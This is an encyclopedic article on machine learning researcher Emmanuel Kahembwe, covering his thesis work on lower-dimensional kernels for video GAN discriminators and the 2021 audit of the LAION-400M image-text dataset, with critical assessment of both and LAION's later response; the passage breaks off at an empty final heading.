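# Emmanuel Kahembwe: video generation research, the LAION-400M audit and work on AI standards

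## Education in Edinburgh and research on video generation

Emmanuel Kahembwe is a machine learning researcher who works on technical standards for artificial intelligence and robotics. Kahembwe earned a doctorate in Edinburgh for research on neural networks that generate video. In 2021 Kahembwe, Abeba Birhane and Vinay Uday Prabhu wrote the first critical audit of LAION-400M, a public dataset of links to about 414 million web images and their descriptions. According to an undated biography on the OECD's website, Kahembwe heads VDE UK, the British arm of a German engineering association, and chairs the UK's national committee on robotics standards.

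### Degrees and early work

The OECD biography lists Kahembwe's degrees without dates or subjects: a BSc from Napier University, an MSc from the University of Edinburgh, and a PhD that appears twice, once under Edinburgh and once under Heriot-Watt University, also in the city. The two entries are almost certainly one doctorate. The Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *Annual Review 2018/2019* lists Kahembwe in the 2014 intake of a doctoral training centre that the two universities run together. Students there have supervisors from both universities and "graduate with a joint PhD". This describes the centre's students in general, not Kahembwe by name, but two separate doctorates from partner universities over the same years would be very unusual.

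Kahembwe's thesis, *Efficient methods and architectures for deep neural network sequence models*, is dated 30 November 2021. The University of Edinburgh's repository lists it under the surname Mbabazi, with Emmanuel Kahembwe as the given names, so it is cited here as Mbabazi (2021). Subramanian Ramamoorthy and Zhibin Li, both at Edinburgh, supervised it, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public body, funded it.

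The Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' profile page, *Dr Emmanuel Kahembwe*, describes a doctoral project on a different subject, a robot that works alongside a person (for example, assembling objects on a table). The robot would have to work out what the person was doing, such as handing something over, reaching, or just moving about, and quickly choose a helpful motion. The plan was to sort human and robot motions into categories in advance, so that the robot would have little to compute in the moment.

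Most of Kahembwe's publications from these years are about subjects other than robotics. Black in AI (2017), a group that works to increase the participation of Black researchers in the field, accepted Kahembwe's poster "Language Guided Pixel-Space Planning" for its first workshop, held in Long Beach, California, on 8 December 2017. The poster's title still sounds fairly close to robotics. "Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models" followed in 2018 as a conference paper. The Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *Annual Review 2021/2022* lists Ben Krause as its first author and Kahembwe, Iain Murray and Steve Renals as co-authors. Kahembwe then led the work on video.

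### How a GAN learns to make video

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, which may number in the millions. A training program sets the weights by running examples (the training data) through the network, computing a single number for how wrong the output is (the loss), and shifting every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure, repeated many thousands of times, is called gradient descent.

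A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator, G, turns random numbers z into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator, D, receives both real samples and generated ones, and outputs its estimate of the probability that a given sample is real. In the original version, from 2014, both networks train on the same quantity:

V = average of log D(x) over real samples x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random inputs z

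A perfect discriminator outputs 1 for every real sample and 0 for every fake one, which brings V to its maximum of zero. A discriminator that cannot distinguish them and always outputs one half gives V = −1.39. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. The generator receives no real samples, only the signal that passes back through the discriminator, so a badly trained discriminator gives it a poor training signal.

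By 2019, GANs could produce still images that people sometimes struggled to tell from photographs, but GAN videos were easy to spot as fake. In *Lower Dimensional Kernels for Video Discriminators*, Kahembwe and Ramamoorthy (2019) accepted that this was partly because the added dimension of time makes video larger, but they also looked for a cause in the discriminator.

Image discriminators are usually convolutional networks, which slide a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the picture. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the results. A 4×4 kernel has 16 weights and responds to a small visual pattern, such as an edge. The natural extension to video is a 3D kernel. A 4×4×4 kernel, for example, has 64 weights and covers a 4×4 block of pixels across four frames. Every video GAN of the time used 3D kernels in its discriminator,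 but most of the generators needed only 2D ones. Kahembwe and Ramamoorthy therefore asked whether a video discriminator needs 3D kernels at all.

MoCoGAN, a leading video GAN from 2018, had two discriminators, a 3D one for clips and a 2D one for single frames. The 2D discriminator improved the results even though, in principle, the 3D one already received all the same information and more. When Kahembwe and Ramamoorthy rebuilt MoCoGAN, it scored 11.58 on the Inception Score (an automatic measure, explained below, where higher is better) with both discriminators and 11.09 with only the 3D one. MoCoGAN's designers had attributed the benefit to the 2D network's focus on static appearance, but Kahembwe and Ramamoorthy suspected that the 3D network was harder to train.

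### Measuring the curvature

To check this they measured the shape of the loss surface, whose height at each point is the loss for one setting of the weights. Training moves across this surface in steps, and the slope sets the direction of each step. The Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss, describes how the slope changes near each point. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the surface curves along certain directions, and the largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the surface bends most.

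Sharp curvature in one direction is a problem because it limits the step size, which slows progress in all the others. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½λx², where x is the distance from the lowest point and λ is the eigenvalue. A gradient step of size η takes x to (1 − ηλ)x, so if ηλ is more than 2, each step overshoots and lands farther away than the last. If the largest eigenvalue is 100, η has to stay below 0.02, and each step in a direction with an eigenvalue of 1 then covers less than 2% of the remaining distance.

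Kahembwe and Ramamoorthy tracked the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues of MoCoGAN's 3D discriminator throughout training. The discriminator has 2.7 million parameters, so its full Hessian would have more than seven trillion entries, too many to compute in practice. However, the Hessian can be multiplied by a vector without writing out the matrix, and the Lanczos algorithm, a standard routine, can recover the leading eigenvalues from such products.

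MoCoGAN suited the purpose well because the designs of its two discriminators differ only in the dimension of their kernels. The 3D discriminator's eigenvalues were almost ten times as large overall as those of the 2D discriminator. Both networks also had extreme outliers, single eigenvalues far above the rest, which appeared early in training in the 2D network but persisted to the end in the 3D network.

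Kahembwe and Ramamoorthy tested whether the difference in curvature arose simply because 3D kernels have more weights. They trained a 2D discriminator with 8×8 kernels, which have the same 64 weights as a 4×4×4 kernel, and its curvature stayed close to that of the ordinary 2D network. They also shrank the 3D kernels to 2×2×2, which have eight weights, half as many as a 4×4 kernel. The curvature still looked like that of the full 3D network, at least until training collapsed. The choice of data did not explain the gap between the 2D and 3D networks either, because it was about as wide on UCF-101, a varied collection of 13,320 clips of people performing 101 kinds of action, as on MUG-FED, in which volunteers make facial expressions against a fixed background.

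This is good evidence that kernel dimension and curvature go together, but it is less certain that curvature is what lowers the score. The 2D discriminator had the smoothest surface in the MoCoGAN comparison, yet it scored only 8.26 when used alone, presumably because a network that processes one frame at a time cannot penalise bad motion. The closest to a direct test was a comparison using TGAN, a 2017 model with a single 3D discriminator. TGAN's designers had added a procedure that repeatedly trims the weights so that the output cannot change too abruptly with the input. With trimming, the loss surface was much smoother and the score was 11.93, while without it the curvature grew during training and the score was 8.98. Both runs used the same kernels, which supports the idea that curvature affects the score, although trimming affects more than curvature.

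### Splitting the kernel

The main remedy was to replace a 3D kernel with a 2D kernel for space followed by a 1D kernel for time. Researchers in video recognition had already done this with good results. If A is a 4×4 grid of numbers and b is a list of four numbers, the combined kernel has the entries K(i, j, t) = A(i, j) × b(t). The split version has 16 + 4 = 20 weights, compared with 64 for a full 4×4×4 kernel.

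The saving limits what each kernel can detect. A split kernel responds to one fixed spatial pattern and can only make it stronger or weaker from frame to frame. By itself, it cannot pick out a dot that moves one pixel to the right in every frame, because the spatial pattern changes. Kahembwe and Ramamoorthy put a simple nonlinear function between the two steps, and a network with several such layers can recover some of what a single split kernel loses. Their design assumes that most of the information a discriminator needs about small-scale motion is simple enough for this approach.

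Each layer of a real network has many channels, or parallel streams of features, which changes the arithmetic slightly. The second layer of TGAN's discriminator turns 64 channels into 128, which takes 524,288 weights with 4×4×4 kernels. Splitting the kernels into spatial and temporal parts reduces this to 196,608, and removing the temporal part reduces it to 131,072.

Kahembwe and Ramamoorthy tried splitting only the first layer, then the first two, three and four, and made the remaining 3D layers purely 2D. Splitting all four gave a score of 12.45 with 4.2 million discriminator parameters. Splitting only the first two gave 13.62 with 2.8 million, the best result of the set, and this version became TGAN-F. Its discriminator handles time only in its first two layers. Much of the saving in parameters, and perhaps some of the improvement in score, therefore comes from not processing time in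 the later layers.

They also tested a discriminator with no time kernels. It shifts a quarter of the channels one frame forward and another quarter one frame back, so that a 2D kernel processes neighbouring frames together. With this discriminator, TGAN scored 12.32. Kahembwe and Ramamoorthy describe the improvement as around 10%, but it is closer to 3% over their own baseline of 11.93. Shifting also often lengthened training by 10 to 40%, so splitting was clearly the better approach.

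### What the results amount to

The Inception Score is calculated using a separate network, trained to recognise the 101 actions in UCF-101, which classifies 10,000 generated clips. The score is high if the network assigns a high probability to one action for each clip and its predictions across all the clips are spread over many actions. Scores can range from 1 to 101. The score is a rough measure, sensitive to picture size and software details, and Kahembwe and Ramamoorthy advise caution with it.

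At 64×64 pixels, replacing TGAN's original discriminator with the TGAN-F one, without retuning the other training settings, raised the score by about 14%, from 11.93 to 13.62. The change also cut the discriminator from 11 million parameters to 2.8 million, and the leading eigenvalues fell by more than half.

In the same experiments, however, the original TGAN, with its 3D discriminator unchanged, scored 13.28 when trained on clips with frames skipped. It did better than TGAN-F on a second measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated clips with real ones (8,798 against 8,943, where lower is better). Kahembwe and Ramamoorthy make the fair point that TGAN-F did not use frame skipping. But a simple change to the data helped almost as much as the new architecture did, so the architecture's contribution to quality looks modest, while its contribution to efficiency is much clearer.

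MoCoGAN's score rose only from 11.58 to 11.60 with the new discriminator, which had less than a third as many parameters as the original. Kahembwe and Ramamoorthy suspected that the new discriminator was too small for the job. Adding a constraint similar in purpose to TGAN's trimming raised the score to 12.33, and giving MoCoGAN the TGAN-F discriminator raised it to 12.53. MoCoGAN's designers had published a score of 12.42 for their original system, which Kahembwe and Ramamoorthy could match only by doubling the number of channels throughout the model.

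People also rated the face videos, but not the UCF-101 videos. They saw two large tiled videos side by side, each made up of many generated clips, and compared them for quality and diversity. They preferred TGAN-F to TGAN on quality by 58.4% to 41.6%, and the two tied on diversity. They preferred TGAN-F to MoCoGAN much more strongly, by 75% to 25% on quality and 83.4% to 16.6% on diversity. Kahembwe and Ramamoorthy do not give the number of raters. All the percentages they report are close to multiples of one twelfth, so there may have been as few as twelve votes per comparison. In that case, TGAN-F beat TGAN on quality by seven votes to five, which is weak evidence of a real difference.

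The paper's boldest claim is that lower-dimensional discriminators can double the performance of TGAN. It rests on an Inception Score of 22.91, 1.92 times the original 11.93. But the 22.91 comes from video at 128×128 pixels, and from a generator with twice as many channels for making images and four times as many for handling time. The training clips also covered twice as much time. Larger pictures alone raise the Inception Score. Real UCF-101 clips score 59.61 at 64×64 and 90.78 at 128×128. A fairer comparison divides each model's score by the score of real video of the same size. Kahembwe and Ramamoorthy do not do this, so the percentages in the last column below are calculated from their figures.

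| Model | Frame size | Inception Score | Real video at that size | Share of real-video score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGAN, as rebuilt | 64×64 | 11.93 | 59.61 | 20.0% |
| TGAN-F | 64×64 | 13.62 | 59.61 | 22.8% |
| TGAN-F | 128×128 | 16.85 | 90.78 | 18.6% |
| TGAN-F, enlarged | 128×128 | 22.91 | 90.78 | 25.2% |

By this calculation, the improvement is from about 20% to about 25%, far short of double. TGAN-F without the enlargements scores slightly worse at 128×128 than the old model did at 64×64. Most of the later rise came from widening the image generator, which alone brought the score to 20.35. The Inception Score does not measure quality on an even scale, so these percentages are only a rough guide. A result for the original 3D discriminator at 128×128 would have settled the question, but there is none.

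The claim about computing requirements is better supported. The enlarged model has 70 million parameters and was trained on one graphics processor with 12 gigabytes of memory. The strongest rival at the time, TGANv2, scored 22.70 at a somewhat higher resolution, with 200 million parameters and four processors. The smaller discriminator left room for the bigger generator, so the new design contributed to the 22.91, but less directly than "double the performance" suggests. The doubling claim remains in the abstract of the journal version, Kahembwe and Ramamoorthy (2020), *Lower dimensional kernels for video discriminators*, published in a special issue of *Neural Networks*.

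Research on video generation has since explored alternatives to the plain GAN. In *Long video generation using the VAE-GAN method*, Yang (2024) writes that GANs produce sharp video but need a lot of computing power and suffer from mode collapse, in which a generator keeps producing the same few kinds of sample. Yang proposes transformer-based networks and hybrids of GANs with variational autoencoders, a type of generator that needs less computing power but produces blurrier output.

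Kahembwe's thesis places the discriminator work within a wider argument about cost. It argues that the best neural networks had grown so large that most scientists could not afford to work with them, and that video made the problem worse than almost any other kind of data. One answer was to design cheaper architectures, and another was to let a model keep learning after its training had officially finished. The 2018 paper with Krause, Murray and Renals is based on the second idea. As the model works through a sequence, it keeps adjusting its weights to what it has just seen, so an unusual name early in a text becomes easier to predict later on. Kahembwe conjectures from this that "intelligent systems should never stop training", and also claims that results from a single ordinary graphics processor often beat those of models trained on hundreds. For video, the closest published comparison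 is with TGANv2, which used four graphics processors.

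## What the 2021 audit of LAION-400M examined and found

In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) examined LAION-400M, a dataset for training large neural networks, within weeks of its release. They typed ordinary words into its search page, counted explicit terms in its captions, and tested the filter used to select its images.

### How LAION-400M was made

In early 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, which scores how well a piece of text matches an image, and DALL-E, which generates an image from a description. OpenAI kept the image-text pairs it had trained them on private, and released small and medium versions of CLIP but not DALL-E. Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, writes that the largest open datasets of this kind had around 10 million pairs, too few to match the best models. Schuhmann's group, LAION, set out to build a public dataset of the size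 OpenAI had used. Volunteers, including members of a Reddit community for data hoarders, built it in a few months by running the software on their own machines.

LAION built the dataset from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. LAION's software read the part of the archive that lists each page's links and images, and picked out every image that had alt text. Alt text is a description that a page's author attaches to an image so that screen-reading software can read it aloud to someone who cannot see the picture. LAION used alt text as a free source of captions, though it was not a very good one. Birhane and colleagues cite research showing that even popular websites provide alt text for only about half of their images, and note that many site owners write it to attract search engines.

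The software downloaded each image and threw out pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image, along with repeats of the same link and text. CLIP then scored what remained. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers (512 of them in the version LAION used) and another that turns text into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained the two networks together so that the lists for a matching image and caption, treated as arrows in space, point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists, a and b, line up:

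cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the result is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

LAION dropped every pair that CLIP scored below 0.3. This cut-off is stricter than it sounds, because CLIP's scores for real captions are generally low, and some accurate descriptions among OpenAI's own examples fall below 0.3. According to Schuhmann, LAION chose 0.3 after people judged how well texts and images matched at various cut-offs. Values of 0.28 and 0.29 also seemed fine in many cases, but the group preferred to be strict. The final dataset had 413,871,335 pairs. LAION published the links and captions, and anyone who wanted the images had to download them from the original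 websites.

LAION also used CLIP to flag images that were "not safe for work", or NSFW. CLIP compared each image with a list of category words, some ordinary ("selfie", "landscape") and some sexual. LAION labeled an image "NSFW" if its two best matches were both sexual, "UNSURE" if only one was, and "UNLIKELY" if neither was. It deleted images labeled "NSFW" or "UNSURE" that it linked to children or animals, because they might be illegal. It kept the other explicit images, with their labels, so that users could remove them.

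LAION checked 3,456 image-text pairs by hand. Twelve were NSFW, and the dataset's NSFW flag had missed eight of them and wrongly flagged 73 harmless pairs. Schuhmann concluded that NSFW content made up less than 1% of the dataset and was therefore not an issue. But 12 in 3,456 is about 0.35%, and at that rate 400 million pairs would include roughly 1.4 million NSFW ones. Twelve cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the number is clearly large.

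### How the audit came about

Birhane and Prabhu had examined image datasets before. Birhane, who trained as a cognitive scientist, recalls in an interview in Associated Press' *AI industry is influencing the world* being placed in a lab full of machine learning researchers, where hardly anyone asked what was in their datasets. In 2020 Birhane, then a doctoral student at University College Dublin, and Prabhu, then chief scientist at a privacy start-up, examined 80 Million Tiny Images, a widely used collection from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They found thousands of images labelled with racist and misogynistic insults. They also searched ImageNet, probably the best-known image dataset in the field, with automated classifiers and confirmed by eye that 62 pictures were pornographic or had apparently been taken without the subject's consent.

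MIT withdrew Tiny Images and asked researchers to delete their copies. Lero, the Irish research centre where Birhane worked, describes this as a direct result of the audit. The Next Web (2020) reports that MIT acted after The Register, a technology news site, contacted it. In its apology, MIT attributed the labels to an automated procedure that took nouns from WordNet, a large database of English words. It also said that the dataset was too big, and its 32×32-pixel images too small, for people to check easily by eye.

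LAION-400M had about five times as many images, but it came with a search page that let anyone search them. Users soon complained that harmless searches brought up violent and pornographic pictures, and Birhane and colleagues followed up on these complaints.

It is not clear what Kahembwe did on the project. An asterisk on the paper marks Birhane and Prabhu as equal contributors, while Kahembwe is listed third, without an asterisk. Neither the main text nor the appendix describes who did which part, and Business Post's *Research finds AI training system filled with misogynistic, pornographic and racist data* names Kahembwe only as one of the two people Birhane worked with. The only hint about the division of labour is that the code for the caption experiment is in Prabhu's online repository. It therefore makes sense to credit the findings to all three.

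The three authors did the audit away from their offices so that colleagues would not see the images. They and the people who helped them reported varying degrees of discomfort, nausea and headache.

### Searching with ordinary words

The search page used CLIP to turn a typed word into a list of numbers, then showed the images whose lists were closest. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe used the version online on 12 September 2021. They searched for adjectives ("big", "small"), nationalities and ethnic terms ("Indian", "Nigerian", "Latina") and words for relatives ("aunty", "mummy", and "abuela", Spanish for grandmother). All of these returned images that clearly came from pornographic websites. Some showed rape, and others were doctored photographs of famous women.

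They also tried words that might bring out stereotypes, such as "CEO", "beautiful", "handsome", "African", "European", "terrorist" and "best president". They judged that the results favoured English-speaking and European points of view, and that some were potentially white supremacist. This finding depends more on interpretation than the first. For both, they present screenshots as evidence, blurred by hand where necessary, but do not count how many results were explicit or stereotyped.

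The screenshots are good evidence that the images were in the dataset, but much weaker evidence of how common such images were, because a search page shows only the closest matches out of 414 million. If CLIP associates 50 pornographic pictures most strongly with "aunty", they will fill a 50-picture page even if the dataset also contains 10,000 family photographs of aunts. Birhane and colleagues accepted that the search tool might be responsible for some of what they had found, so they turned to the captions, which they could search without CLIP.

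A skewed search tool is also a finding, because anyone who built an image search from LAION-400M and CLIP could expect similar results. Similarity searches can also uncover material that nobody would come across by chance. In *Privacy in Image Datasets*, Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2025) used one to find pregnancy ultrasounds in LAION-400M, and detected thousands of names, locations and other private details in them.

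### Counting explicit terms

For the second test, Birhane and colleagues downloaded the 32 files that hold the dataset's links, captions and flags. They selected every pair with "Desi", "Nun" or "Latina" in its caption, three words that had repeatedly brought up explicit images on the search page. ("Desi" is a word that people of South Asian origin use for themselves and their culture.) They then counted how many of these pairs had at least one of seven terms in the caption or link: "porn", "hot", "adult", "xxxx", "sex", "rape" and a common swear word. The last three columns of the table show how LAION's flag labelled the images in the pairs they counted.

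| Word in caption | Pairs found | Pairs with an explicit term | Flag: NSFW | Flag: UNSURE | Flag: UNLIKELY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34.1%) | 164 | 2,291 | 9,327 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16.5%) | 273 | 863 | 1,623 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28.2%) | 918 | 5,724 | 4,013 |

(The paper gives 16.4% for "Nun", which is the same figure cut short instead of rounded. The flags for "Nun" and "Latina" add up to two and three fewer than the totals, so a handful of pairs probably had no flag.)

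The two methods differ most on "Desi". Of the 11,782 pairs with an explicit term, the flag marked 164 (1.4%) as NSFW, 19.4% as unsure and 79.2% as unlikely to be explicit. Removing everything labeled "NSFW", one of the methods LAION suggested for getting a "safe" subset, would have left 11,618 of these pairs.

Birhane and colleagues take this as a sign that the flag is unreliable. They are probably right, since it also missed eight of the twelve NSFW images in LAION's own check. However, not all of the 11,618 pairs are mistakes by the flag, because it depends only on the image, while the word count depends only on the text. The audit found a category of harmless pictures with sexual or abusive captions. These pairs are a problem for anyone training a model on both text and images, but a flag based only on the image should pass them.

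The count may also include pairs with nothing explicit in the image or the text, if the search matched any run of letters rather than whole words. The letters "hot" occur inside "photo", "hotel" and "screenshot", "sex" occurs inside "Essex", and "rape" occurs inside "grape". Links are especially likely to produce such matches, because many websites keep their pictures in a folder called "photos". The paper mentions only "a simple string-match search", and the code for the count does not seem to be public.

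The authors probably matched "Desi" as a whole word. A search for any run of letters would also have found "desi" inside "design", which alone should produce far more than 34,516 hits among 414 million captions. They may have treated the seven explicit terms differently, though, so an overcount remains possible. Even a whole-word search would count a shop's caption for an adult nun costume as explicit.

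The list can also miss explicit material. It leaves out obvious terms such as "nude", and as printed it has "xxxx" but not the much more common "xxx". It would also miss an explicit picture with a bland caption and link.

The authors do not report a comparison with neutral words, which would have helped a lot. If 15% of captions containing "teacher" or "bicycle" had also matched the list, the figure for "Nun" would mean very little. The differences between the three words are a bit more informative. Accidental matches with "photo" or "hotel" should raise all three percentages, so they would not easily explain why the rate for "Desi" is twice the rate for "Nun", unless captions with "Desi" mention photos and hotels much more often.

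None of the three percentages applies to the dataset as a whole. The authors chose these words because they had already produced explicit results, and the matching pairs make up only about 0.02% of LAION-400M. A rate of 34% for one such word is compatible with LAION's claim that less than 1% of the dataset was NSFW. The test shows that explicit material was concentrated around certain groups of people, especially women, which a low average can hide.

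Estimating an overall rate requires a random sample. Two years later, *Into the LAION's Den*, by Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues but not Kahembwe, reported the results of running 3.2 million randomly chosen captions from LAION-400M through a hate speech detector. The detector classed 0.298% as hateful, aggressive or targeted at a particular group. This is a sounder figure for the dataset as a whole, but it measures hostile language rather than pornography, so it neither confirms nor corrects the 2021 percentages.

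### What the filter lets through

The remaining experiment tested the 0.3 cut-off. Birhane and colleagues took a well-known photograph of the American astronaut Eileen Collins and wrote two captions for it. One described a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag, and CLIP scored it 0.28. The other described a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit with the American flag, and CLIP scored it 0.31. If both had appeared in Common Crawl, LAION's filter would have dropped the accurate caption and kept the demeaning one. Similarly, for an official portrait of Barack Obama, a caption calling him a former president scored below 0.3, while one repeating the false claim that he was an illegal president born in Kenya scored above it.

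The authors attribute these results to biases that CLIP learned in training. CLIP did have such biases. OpenAI's researchers had reported that in one test it put about 14% of images of Black people under degrading labels, such as the names of animals. But the captions also differ in how specific they are. The "housewife" caption mentions a smile and an orange jumpsuit, both visible in the photograph, and the "astronaut" caption mentions neither. The extra detail could account for some or all of the 0.03 difference. Scoring "a smiling astronaut in an orange jumpsuit" would have been a simple way to test this. Similarly, "a former president" fits dozens of people, while the mention of Kenya points to Obama.

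Even so, the examples reveal a weakness in the filter. It tests whether CLIP associates a text with an image, so a false or insulting caption can pass as easily as a true one, or more easily if it is more specific. The authors made up all four captions, so how often this happened in LAION-400M is unknown. They say such examples were very easy to produce, and they published the code so that readers could test their own captions.

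They also examined CLIP's internal workings with a public OpenAI tool that shows which pictures and phrases each unit of a network responds to most strongly. Unit 1,543 in one layer responded to explicit images and sexual phrases. This was a different version of CLIP from the one LAION used, but OpenAI had trained both on the same private data. A network is unlikely to develop such a unit unless its training data includes a good deal of explicit material, so the private dataset that LAION's volunteers were trying to match probably contained plenty too.

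## What the authors argued and what happened to the dataset

After reporting their tests, Birhane and colleagues use the second half of the 2021 paper to discuss how researchers should build, clean and share large datasets. This discussion is the fullest statement of opinion with Kahembwe's name on it, though it is the joint view of all three authors.

### Scale and noise

The authors first argued against a belief they call "scale beats noise", which holds that the correct captions in a large enough dataset make up for the bad ones. Google researchers had argued for it earlier in 2021, when they introduced ALIGN, a model they trained on more than a billion web images and their alt text. They skipped the expensive filtering that earlier projects had used, so many of the captions did not match their images.

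Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe objected that this makes careful selection look like a mere burden. They did not test the claim, but there is a statistical reason to doubt it, which is that averaging removes random errors but not errors in the same direction. If a tenth of the web images captioned "nun" are pornographic, a dataset ten times as large will have the same proportion of pornographic images under that caption, and ten times as many of them.

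Scale does help with accuracy, though. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained the same type of CLIP model on LAION-400M and on a set of 2.3 billion English pairs. With equal computing power, the larger set raised accuracy on ImageNet from 73.9% to 75.4%. But ImageNet tests whether a model can name the object in a photograph, and it could easily miss a tendency to sexualise women. Google and the three critics could therefore both be right, since Google's claim was about accuracy and theirs was about stereotypes.

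### Cheap to collect, expensive to clean

LAION's fund-raising page estimated that every $5,000 would add at least a billion pairs to the dataset. The authors contrast this with the cost of cleaning the data but give no figure for it. As a rough illustration, looking at a billion pairs for one second each would take a person about 278,000 hours. At $10 an hour, that would cost about $2.8 million, more than 500 times the cost of collection.

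The authors' main example is ImageNet, which has fewer than 15 million images. Its curators released it in 2009 but waited until 2019 to recommend removing 2,674 of its 2,832 categories for people. Other researchers largely kept training on the full version anyway. If such a prominent team struggled with 15 million images, they argued, the effort for billions of images would be "undeniably astronomical".

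Software can do some of this work with little computing power. For LAION-5B, the successor to LAION-400M, LAION needed only 32 graphics processors and about a week to compute the image features used by its detector for explicit pictures. But the authors trusted automatic filtering less than any other kind of cleaning. They expected it to miss abusive material and, if it ignored context, to remove harmless material by and about marginalised people.

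The authors also asked whether an organisation should release a dataset that it cannot clean. If not, perhaps only the largest companies could build such datasets, and LAION had set out to end that concentration. The paper does not resolve this tension.

### What goes into a model

Some AI researchers believe that training on "all available data" could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities. The authors doubted this, but mostly asked what such training would involve, including how many images of rape a system would need to "understand" the world. They argued that the people who build AI benefit most from it while marginalized people are harmed most when it fails, and asked whether better predictive text or image search was worth that harm.

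The passage consists mostly of questions and omits the obvious reply that a model may need some exposure to abusive material to recognise and block it. But that reply would justify a small, controlled collection for specialists, not whatever a web crawl picks up.

The authors also worried that models themselves could contain illegal images. They described a trained network, in the simplest case, as a compressed version of its training data, and cited research showing that large networks memorise some examples that appear only once in that data. A model might therefore reproduce an illegal image, and someone might even use its weights to smuggle such images past systems that scan for them.

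In 2021 this was largely speculation. The authors pointed to the unit in CLIP that responds to explicit images, which shows that the network had learned the concept but not that anyone could recover particular photographs. The smuggling scenario is still conjecture, but the evidence for memorisation has since become stronger. In their 2023 comparison of two LAION datasets, Birhane and colleagues cite work showing that image generators can reproduce pictures that appear many times in the training data.

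The authors ask what rate of sexual abuse images anyone would accept in a dataset of a billion, and point out that a rate of 0.1% would mean a million images of children being assaulted. This passage is easy to misquote because the rate was hypothetical, not measured. The Stanford study described below verified 1,008 sexual abuse images in a dataset of about 5.85 billion, or roughly one in 5.8 million. The hypothetical rate is about 5,800 times higher.

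The authors thought it "almost certain" that the private datasets of large technology companies had the same problems as LAION-400M, so they called for independent auditors who could go into these companies, examine the data and publish what they found. Their evidence about private data was thin, since it came mainly from CLIP's behaviour, but the lack of evidence is also a reason to want audits.

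### The case against retraction

Despite their harsh findings, the authors urged LAION to keep the dataset available to researchers and wrote that they did not believe "retraction is the right answer". They praised LAION for letting people see the kind of data that companies usually hide, but wanted a stricter licence that would limit LAION-400M to non-commercial research.

LAION had released its links and captions under CC-BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that allows almost any use, including commercial use, if the user gives credit. It said the images remained under their own copyright. The authors called this a "diffusion of responsibility" because it left users to sort out the copyright and privacy problems.

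They opposed retraction for two reasons. First, withdrawn datasets keep circulating. Research they cite on three of them, including Tiny Images, found copies on file-sharing sites and hundreds of later papers that used the data. Second, nobody outside a company can examine its closed datasets, so withdrawal would leave researchers with even less to study.

The first reason also counts against the authors' own proposal, because if people ignore a retraction, many will ignore a licence too. Creative Commons licences are also irrevocable, so anyone who already had LAION-400M could have kept using it on the old terms.

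The authors also believed that some of the linked images were illegal. A research licence does not make it lawful to possess images of child sexual abuse, and it does not help the people in them. The authors conceded that the rights of the people depicted "remain unaddressed". Withdrawing the dataset temporarily, cleaning it and then releasing it to researchers under controls would have fitted their aims better than a permanent retraction or a new licence alone. LAION eventually did something close to this, but only after a much more serious finding.

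### LAION's reply

LAION responded most fully with LAION-5B, a set of 5.85 billion pairs that it began distributing in March 2022. In the accompanying paper, Schuhmann and colleagues cite the 2021 audit as an example of several groups' work on LAION-400M. They write that, "motivated by these findings", they improved the labels for inappropriate content and added a watermark detector. This is direct evidence that the audit, along with other work, had an effect.

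The new labels gave each image a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be explicit, instead of placing it in one of three categories. LAION used a separate tool, Q16, to look for violence, degradation and other disturbing content. An early version of the explicit-image detector caught 96.45% of the explicit pictures in a test set that LAION had checked by hand, and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the harmless ones. LAION then moved to a simpler detector based on CLIP, and reported that 3% of the images in LAION-5B were NSFW. That would be about 175 million images, so a detector that missed 3.5% of explicit pictures would miss millions.

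LAION again chose to label most offensive material and leave it in, so that researchers could study it and users could decide what to remove. It still used CLIP to select the pairs, and lowered the cut-off for English from 0.3 to 0.28. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that selecting with CLIP introduces CLIP's biases, and warn against relying on the labels to create a "production-ready" subset. But in an appendix they claim that the labels give confidence that a generator trained on the data "will not result in unexpectedly unsafe images".

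In its documentation for LAION-5B, LAION credits Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe by name with opening the discussion of the dataset's limitations and biases. On the licence, LAION writes "we agree with the authors", authorises the dataset for purely academic work and strongly advises against using it in products. Yet the same document gives the licence as CC-BY 4.0, which permits commercial use.

One of LAION-5B's sponsors was Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator trained on parts of the dataset. The advice against commercial use therefore had little practical effect. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, defended open release by saying that AI would be "much safer and much more fair" if everyone could benefit from the data (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023, *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*). O'Brien and Hadero also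 report that Google decided in 2022 not to release Imagen, an image generator built with LAION data, after an audit found pornography and racist slurs. They do not say who did the audit, so their report is not evidence that the 2021 paper influenced the decision.

### Did hateful text increase with size?

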